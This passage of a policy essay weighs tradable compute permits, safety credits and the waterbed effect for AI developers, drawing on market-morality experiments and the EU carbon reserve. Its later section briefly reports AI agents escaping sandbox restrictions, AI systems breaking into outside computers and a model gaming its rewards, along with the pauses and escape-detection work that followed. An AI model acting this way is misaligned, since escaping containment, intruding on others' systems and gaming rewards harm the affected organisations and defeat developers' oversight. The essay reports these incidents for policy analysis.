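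Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) argue in *Morals in multi-unit markets* that these experiments use the wrong kind of market. If each person can trade only one unit, a trader who refuses usually prevents a sale, but in most real markets another trader can step in. Their experiment had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a donation of measles vaccines worth about €1.50. They varied how many units each person could trade. They also had people make repeated decisions alone, to account for the effect of repetition.

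| | Share of people who tried to trade for a tiny gain |
|---|---|
| Each trader can trade one unit | 16% |
| Each trader can trade three units, in a market three times as large | 32% |
| Any one trader can supply or buy for the whole market | 83% |

In the last of these markets, the possibility of replacement led people to trade as if the vaccines didn't matter to them at all. They still judged the trades to be about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did.

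A few unscrupulous traders could have caused this result by making most of the trades. To test that, Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling moral preferences and told them that they were similar in this way. The result was just as bad. In another test, people traded more when they believed that someone else would make the trade if they didn't. After trading, people also underestimated one another's morals. This would be a serious problem for any agreement to slow down AI, because developers might infer from a rival's trading that it cares less about safety than it actually does.

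Some markets have a weaker effect. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao let sellers offer both a product that harmed a third person and a fairer one that cost more to make. The harmful product didn't drive out the fair one. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Swiss consumers chose the fair product 14 percentage points more often when they decided alone than when they bought in a market, and the difference wasn't consistently statistically significant. The difference was slightly larger in China. In *Social Norms and Market Behavior* (2020), Riehm, Fugger and colleagues tested a large and varied sample of Germans and found that most refused to trade when trade harmed others.

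To deal with such mixed results, Huber and colleagues ran many different experiments at once for *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design tests of whether competition harms moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with a total of 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations. This means that a random person from a non-competitive group would behave more morally than one from a competitive group about 52 times in 100. The results also varied a lot between designs, so a researcher who ran only one could have reached a very different conclusion. Competition is not the same as a price or a permit market, but the study is a good reason not to base a policy only on the experiments with mice or day-care centres.

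### Permits and taxes in lecture halls

*Pricing externalities and moral behavior* (Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a permit market. The participants were 1,009 students at the University of Cologne in late 2015. Of these, 395 acted as "producers", who could each earn between €3 and €12 by buying a certificate. Each certificate bought caused a tonne of carbon dioxide to be emitted. For each certificate that went unused, the experimenters bought a real European emission permit and deleted it.

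The other 614 students acted as "judges" and had nothing to gain personally. Under the permit system, a judge chose the total number of certificates that ten producers could buy at auction, while under the tax, a judge chose the price. Some producers read that they would pay a "price" for a certificate, and others that they would pay a "fine" for pollution. Control groups made the same choices with no emissions at stake.

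| | Permit auction | Tax called a price | Tax called a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers who refused to buy | 46.8% | 48.1% | 38.7% |
| Producers who refused with no emissions at stake | 14.3% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Tonnes avoided if everyone sought only profit | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Tonnes avoided given people's actual choices | 7.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Average price where judges allowed some trade | €2.59 | €8.46 | €7.85 |

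Nearly half the student producers under the auction of tradable permits gave up any chance of profit. About one in seven did so even when there were no emissions, so roughly a third of the producers seem to have stayed out for moral reasons. The share was similar under the tax, so neither way of pricing emissions destroyed everyone's moral motive.

Refusing to emit a tonne under the tax kept that tonne from being emitted, but under the permit auction, a refusal often just left a cheaper permit for someone else. The permit price fell to zero in 38.7 per cent of the auction markets where judges allowed some trade.

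The wording of the tax made no significant difference. Slightly more people bought when it was called a fine, the opposite of what Sandel's distinction between fines and fees would suggest. But changing one word in the instructions is a weak test of his argument, because a real fine also comes with a law, a public accusation and perhaps some embarrassment.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that no group could emit carbon dioxide without facing a price or a cap. If 70 per cent of students in such a group would have refused, the price would have removed much of their moral motive, whereas if 30 per cent would have refused, the price would have strengthened that motive. The experiment compares two ways of pricing pollution, so it can't be used to determine whether pricing itself weakens moral motives.

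The estimate of tonnes avoided is also less certain than it looks. Ockenfels and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets for each system by repeatedly drawing from choices that students had made. They treat these as 1,000 separate observations in their statistical tests, but they could have simulated more markets without collecting any more data. The evidence on producers comes from the choices of only 75 to 79 people under each system. These people also earned only about €2 on average.

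These results seem to conflict with those of Ziegler and colleagues. Buyers in the Cologne auction could have told themselves that someone else would use the permit, but nearly half refused to buy one. They may not have noticed that refusing could be futile, or they may have cared about not causing harm themselves, whatever the total harm. They also made a single decision on paper, while Ziegler's participants watched other people trade over several rounds, which probably made that excuse much harder to ignore.

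Which motive people have matters for policy. Wißler (2022) describes a theoretical study by Fabian Herweg of the University of Bayreuth that assumes many households, companies and towns will cut emissions for moral reasons only if their cuts affect the total. On that assumption, emissions trading weakens their motive. The Cologne students behaved more like people who would limit their emissions whether or not this affected the total.

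### Cleaning up one's own mess

*Clean up your own mess* (Jakob, Kübler and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people feel a special duty to deal with harm they have caused. According to a summary by the German climate institute PIK, *Climate policy underestimates moral responsibility of polluters* (2017), the researchers put 60 Berlin students into pairs and asked one student in each pair to throw chickpeas into a bowl. Most of the chickpeas landed on the floor. The thrower could clean them up or leave the job to the partner, in which case both would earn twice as much.

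Sixty per cent of the throwers cleaned up anyway, compared with 30 per cent of a control group where the chickpeas were already on the floor. The difference is large, but the sample was small. The 60 students made only 30 pairs, so only about 18 throwers cleaned up. Chickpeas are also a very mild kind of pollution.

If anything, these people kept their moral motive when it cost them money, so the experiment doesn't show that a market erodes such motives. It does show why people may dislike a market that works well. The partner's offer is very like a safety credit. If developer A can do B's safety work for less, both companies gain, yet B's staff may still think that B should do its own. That would reduce the savings from trade, but it would also help sustain B's safety work on its own systems. One of the researchers, Jan Steckel, concluded that a carbon tax might sometimes be easier to explain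 to the public than emissions trading.

### When prices strengthen norms

People can also take a price as a sign that a problem is serious. In *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, Eßer studied demand for fuel in a 2024 survey experiment with 2,600 people in Germany, with real money at stake. Drawing attention to the carbon price strengthened people's own motivation on average, the opposite of moral erosion. This is one of the few recent studies of a price that people really pay.

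Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found that incentives often weaken moral motives and less often strengthen them, and they argue that good design can make the two work together. In one well-known success, Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic shopping bags in 2002, and use of the bags fell by about 90 per cent. As in Asnières, people heard the moral reason before they had to pay, in this case through a public campaign, and shoppers apparently took the charge as a reminder of what they ought to do.

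*Market Exposure and Human Morality* (Enke, 2023) compares the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Societies that used money and traded with other communities had more stories about kindness, trust, and guilt or shame over wrongdoing. This may be because people who trust one another trade more, but Enke found similar results when he used closeness to old trade routes to help separate cause from effect. The findings are evidence against the idea that markets corrupt people in general, but much weaker evidence on whether putting a price on one particular duty would weaken people's commitment to it.

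In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Dewatripont and Tirole give a theoretical reply to the fear that competition forces companies to behave badly. They argue that competition makes it easier to win customers by cutting corners, but also reduces the profit on each customer won. In their model, these effects cancel out for companies that care about consequences and make a profit. The exceptions are very ethical suppliers and non-profits, which may have to lower their standards to survive. These exceptions could matter for AI, because OpenAI began as a non-profit and several companies say that safety is part of their purpose.

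### From students to AI companies

Nearly all of these experiments tested individuals who had a few euros or dollars at stake. At a frontier developer, executives, lawyers and a board make the decisions, and a single permit might cost \$1 million. Companies probably have weaker moral motives than people, because investors expect a return and responsibility is already spread among many employees. In the formula above, $m$ would be smaller and $p$ much larger. A permit price is therefore unlikely to make a developer want to use more compute, the way the fine in Haifa made parents late more often.

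But the employees may have strong moral motives, as the July letter signed by more than 1,000 of them suggests, and their influence depends on the arguments they can make at work. Suppose B's safety team wants to do 15 units of safety work at \$3 million each, and credits cost \$2 million each. Without a market, the team can argue that the company owes the public this work. If credits are for sale, the finance director can reply that buying them would save \$15 million, which weakens the team's case even though nobody's moral motives have changed. A price could also help a safety team, because A's team might get a larger budget if the company could sell its surplus.

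Few studies appear to have tested whether a price changes the moral motives of real companies. The closest evidence may be *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), in which Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. This suggests that companies can have a sense of obligation and that explicit threats can weaken it. But the study is about threats, not prices, and the plants chose whether to make the promise.

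We can learn even less from the sulphur dioxide market, because its monitors and automatic penalties gave power station operators little chance to cheat, whatever their motives.

If an authority enforced a compute cap perfectly, weaker moral motives couldn't raise total use, so the damage would come in areas the permits don't cover. A developer that sees the cap as just another cost may report its compute less carefully, tell regulators about fewer near misses, or lobby harder for more permits.

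Safety credits are more vulnerable, because they put a price on work that some developers now do voluntarily. Suppose A sells credits for a few years and then demand collapses, as it did for the credits from destroying waste gas. If A's managers have come to see all safety work above the minimum as a product, they may cut A's safety work from 40 units to the required 25. B also does 25, so the total falls to 50, whereas it would have stayed at 65 without the market. A rule that lets companies trade only 5 units limits the loss to 5 units only if A's motives don't change. It wouldn't prevent this larger cut, because A would still be doing everything the law requires.

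The Haifa studies show such a lasting change is possible, but I would not assume it is likely. Many people in Cologne and Berlin gave up money to do what they thought was right, and companies have reasons besides morality to keep a good safety team. The authority could lower the risk by paying only for specific new projects, so that a developer's ordinary safety work never has a price.

The excuse that somebody else would do it probably carries over best to permit markets. AI developers already justify building powerful systems partly by saying that less careful rivals would otherwise build them first. In a permit market, a developer could sell permits to a reckless company and say that the company would otherwise have bought them elsewhere. Ziegler's results suggest that people can accept this excuse even when they think the sale is wrong. The remedy is to require buyers to get safety approval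 before they can buy from anyone, which makes the excuse untrue because a reckless company then has no other seller.

If Bartling and colleagues are right that moral motives weaken through repetition, banning trade would not be enough to protect them. A safety committee that has approved 50 training runs may think less hard about the next one, even if nobody can buy or sell the approval. Companies could rotate the committee's members and ask outsiders to review some of its decisions.

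### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would compare companies under equally strict fixed quotas, tradable quotas and taxes, and include a group with no quota or tax. It should measure behaviour that the rules neither require nor reward, such as voluntary safety work, early warnings to rivals and the number of errors that auditors find in the company's favour. It should also ask employees separately what they think is right, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because behaviour alone would not show whether people had changed their values or only stopped acting on them.

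Researchers could vary the number of approved sellers to test whether replacement weakens responsibility. They would have to end trading in some places and keep measuring for years to learn whether the effect lasts.

There are too few frontier developers for a study like this. If researchers randomly assigned three of six developers to a permit market, they could choose the three in only 20 ways. Even if all three behaved worse than the other three, chance would produce that result one time in 20. Differences between the companies, such as a new chief executive or a large investment, could easily hide a real effect.

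Carbon markets offer much larger samples. They often cover only plants above a certain size, so researchers could compare hundreds of plants just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. If plants inside the market began to report fewer accidental spills, or spent less on reducing unpriced pollution, that would be much better evidence about companies than the behaviour of parents or students. Researchers could also let some teams inside AI companies trade their compute for safety tests while others keep a fixed amount, then count the problems each group reports without being asked.

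## Voluntary restraint under a fixed cap

Even if a permit market leaves developers' moral motives intact, it can stop those motives from reducing total compute use. When a developer uses less compute than its permits allow and sells the spare permits, another developer can use more. As long as the cap is binding, meaning that developers would use more compute without it, the total stays the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

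### A pause that frees 30 permits

Suppose developers A and B hold 60 permits each under a cap of 120, and both use all of them. A then finds a serious flaw in its safeguards and pauses a large training run, which frees 30 permits. If A sells them to B, total use stays at 120. If permits can't be traded, total use falls to 90.

The last two rows use the earlier assumption that a unit of compute carries 3 units of risk at the less careful developer and 1 at the other.

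| | Before the pause | A pauses and sells | A pauses under a fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units A uses | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Units B uses | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Total use | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Risk if B is less careful | 240 | 300 | 210 |
| Risk if A is less careful | 240 | 180 | 150 |

If B is less careful, A's pause and the sale together raise risk by 25 per cent. But a developer that pauses has often just learned that its own systems are dangerous, so A may well be the riskier of the two. In that case the pause reduces risk even if A sells, though only by two thirds as much as under a fixed quota.

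More generally, suppose A gives up $q$ units and other developers take up a fraction $\lambda$ of them. If each unit carries risk $r_A$ at A and $r_B$ elsewhere, total risk changes by

$$q(\lambda r_B - r_A).$$

The pause lowers risk only if $r_A > \lambda r_B$. Under a fixed quota, $\lambda$ is 0, and under a full waterbed effect, it is 1.

A could also keep the 30 permits and leave them unused, which would lower the total just as a fixed quota does. At \$1 million a permit, its executives would have to explain to shareholders why they had turned down \$30 million. Restraint is even harder if the authority auctions the permits, because a developer that doesn't bid leaves them for its rivals. To lower the total, it would have to buy permits and leave them unused.

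In a market with very few developers, a large enough pause can free more permits than the other developers would use. In the earlier example with a cap of 80, developers A, B and C use 50, 24 and 6 units, and B and C together would use no more than 40 even if permits were free. If A cuts its use by 10 units, B and C take up all 10. If A cuts by 20, they still take up only 10, and total use falls to 70. But if developers can save permits, B and C could buy the other 10 for almost nothing and use them next year.

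### Europe's carbon reserve

The same problem affects people who try to cut their own carbon emissions. The economist Grischa Perino argued in 2015 that reducing your carbon footprint can even harm the climate. For example, the European Union's carbon market covers flights within Europe but not yet petrol for cars. If someone drives instead of flying, the airline's spare permits let someone else emit more, and the car's emissions add to the total.

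A carbon tax avoids this, because one person's restraint doesn't make it cheaper for anyone else to emit. Herweg and Schmidt (2022), in *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-Conscious Consumers*, find that a tax complements voluntary efforts. Under emissions trading, buying and deleting permits leads to more emissions in their theoretical model. Investing in offsets increases welfare, but in practice that would require better offsets than most on the market.

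The EU has partly removed the waterbed effect with a reserve, which began operating in 2019. Dwyer (2026), in *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action*, compares it to an overflow container. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, give the main rules:

- If more than 833 million unused permits are in circulation, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of them by holding back permits from auctions.
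- If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million.
- The EU cancels any permits in the reserve above 400 million.

Suppose a coal plant closes early and leaves one permit unused. In a simplified version of these rules, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of that permit in the first year, then 24 per cent of what remains, and so on. After $n$ years it has taken in

$$1 - 0.76^n,$$

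which is 56 per cent after three years and 75 per cent after five. If the EU cancels what the reserve takes in, most of the plant's restraint becomes a real cut. But this works only while the surplus stays above 833 million, which is why Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, called the puncture temporary.

The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. Simulations suggest that when the pandemic reduced demand for permits, the reserve turned much of that fall into lower total emissions instead of lower prices.

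Perino, Willner and colleagues report that economists blame the reserve for making prices more volatile and vulnerable to speculation, and for reversing the effects of other climate policies. A reversal can happen when companies expect a cut in emissions. If a government announces that it will close coal plants in ten years, companies expect permits to be cheap then and save fewer of them now. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in fewer permits, and the EU cancels fewer. A developer that announced a pause for next year could have the same effect on a compute market with a similar reserve.

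Cancellation has also come under political pressure. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed ending it, and in July it proposed halving the reserve's intake rate to 12 per cent. At that rate the reserve would have taken in only 47 per cent of the coal plant's permit after five years. In October, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise its threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament backed the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

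### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Under a tradable cap, their restraint could have entitled rivals to use more compute, but no cap existed.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

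On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by then.

OpenAI paused again in September. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

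Neither company said how much compute its pauses had freed, but it was probably a small fraction of a year's use. Suppose OpenAI had held 60 annual permits and used them evenly over the year, and the training it paused in the summer accounted for half of its use. The two-week summer pause would have freed about 1.2 permits. The September pause would have freed at most 1.8, even if it had stopped all of OpenAI's compute use. At \$1 million a permit, selling the permits freed by either pause would not have made much difference to OpenAI's finances or to the industry's total compute.

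OpenAI might not have sold any permits, because it would have wanted them when training resumed. A developer with spare chips can pause for two weeks and catch up before the year ends. Under an annual quota, a short pause can therefore delay compute use without reducing it, whether or not the quota is tradable.

The delay was still useful. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming. Anthropic used its pause to build a system that detects and blocks escape attempts. Selling permits to a rival would not have undone this work.

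Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which means preventing a race to the bottom. The waterbed effect can completely defeat pacing across the field but leaves pacing within a company largely intact. If OpenAI had kept its largest run on hold for a year and sold the permits, its own models might have become safer, but the industry would have used just as much compute.

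This matters more if pauses become longer or more frequent. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Anthropic's reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused alone. A tradable cap would make that worry more serious, because the developers that carried on could also buy the pausing developer's permits.

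How much quota a pause frees also depends on what the cap covers. If OpenAI moved its chips to other research or to serving customers, it would have had few permits to sell under a cap on total compute, but under a cap on frontier training alone it could have sold the training permits and kept using the chips.

Other safety measures would require extra permits. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. Under a compute cap, Anthropic would have needed permits both for those three days and for repeating them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors, so 100 units of monitored inference would need about 120 permits. A market that paid developers to pause could also make careful training more expensive.

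### What the remedies would cost

A ban on selling permits freed by a safety pause would bring total use in the first example down to 90, but A would lose the \$30 million it could have earned from the sale. Suppose the delay costs A \$20 million. Pausing would then leave A \$10 million better off if it could sell the permits, but \$20 million worse off under the ban. A developer unsure how serious a flaw was might therefore choose not to pause.

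A developer could also evade the bar by describing its pause as maintenance or a change of plan. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong, and companies would be less open if they lost the right to sell permits by admitting to a safety problem. The authority could instead restrict sales by any developer whose compute use fell sharply, but that would also penalize companies that had become more efficient, even though a permit market is supposed to reward efficiency.

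Cancelling unused permits at the end of the year would not affect permits that A had sold in September, because B would already have used them. The authority could instead cancel a share of the permits in every sale. If it cancelled a third, B would get 20 of A's 30 permits and total use would be 110. This would discourage ordinary trades as much as sales during a pause, and raise the permit price for everyone. Europe's experience suggests that governments may weaken a cancellation rule when industry complains about prices.

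A minimum price works differently, by limiting how cheap a pause can make permits for other developers. In the example with a cap of 80, the price is \$1 million before A pauses and gives up 10 units. The authority could enforce a minimum by buying any permits that nobody wants at that price:

| Minimum price | Units A uses | Units B and C use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 80 |
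| \$500,000 | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| \$1 million | 40 | 30 | 70 |

With a minimum price of \$1 million, total use falls by the full amount of compute forgone in the pause. Bruninx and Ovaere similarly conclude that in carbon markets, adjusting the supply of permits in response to prices avoids the waterbed effect, while adjusting it in response to the size of the surplus does not. But the minimum has to be close to the market price. If the price would otherwise be \$3 million, a minimum of \$1 million does nothing until a pause has pushed the price down that far. A high minimum also keeps permits expensive for small developers when demand is weak, and the authority has to pay for the permits it buys.

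Expiry dates stop developers from saving the permits that a pause frees, but not from selling them before they expire. Very short-lived permits would help more, because a buyer can use only as many as its chips allow before the permits expire. Suppose A and B each receive 5 permits a month, and B has enough chips to use about 8.3. If A pauses for a month, B can use only 3.3 of A's permits, and the other 1.7 expire. But A can't use the expired permits to catch up later either, so it would lose more from a short pause with monthly permits than with annual ones. Monthly permits would also make it harder to plan a training run that lasts several months.

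A risk multiplier would also limit the damage if the ratings were accurate. If B needed three permits for each unit of compute, A's 30 permits would let B use only 10 more units, and total risk would stay at 240.

The authority could also buy the permits freed by a pause and cancel them. If it paid the market price, total use would fall to 90 and A would still get its \$30 million, but from the public. Unlike a buyer of safety credits, the authority wouldn't need to know whether A would have paused anyway, because cancelling a permit tightens the cap regardless of A's motive. It would waste money only if the cap weren't binding and nobody else would have used the permits.

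If the authority offered less than the market price, A would sell to B instead, so a cheaper scheme would have to bar private sales during a safety pause. At half the market price, A would receive \$15 million towards its \$20 million cost of delay. Even that payment might be hard to defend in public after an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models hacked another company.
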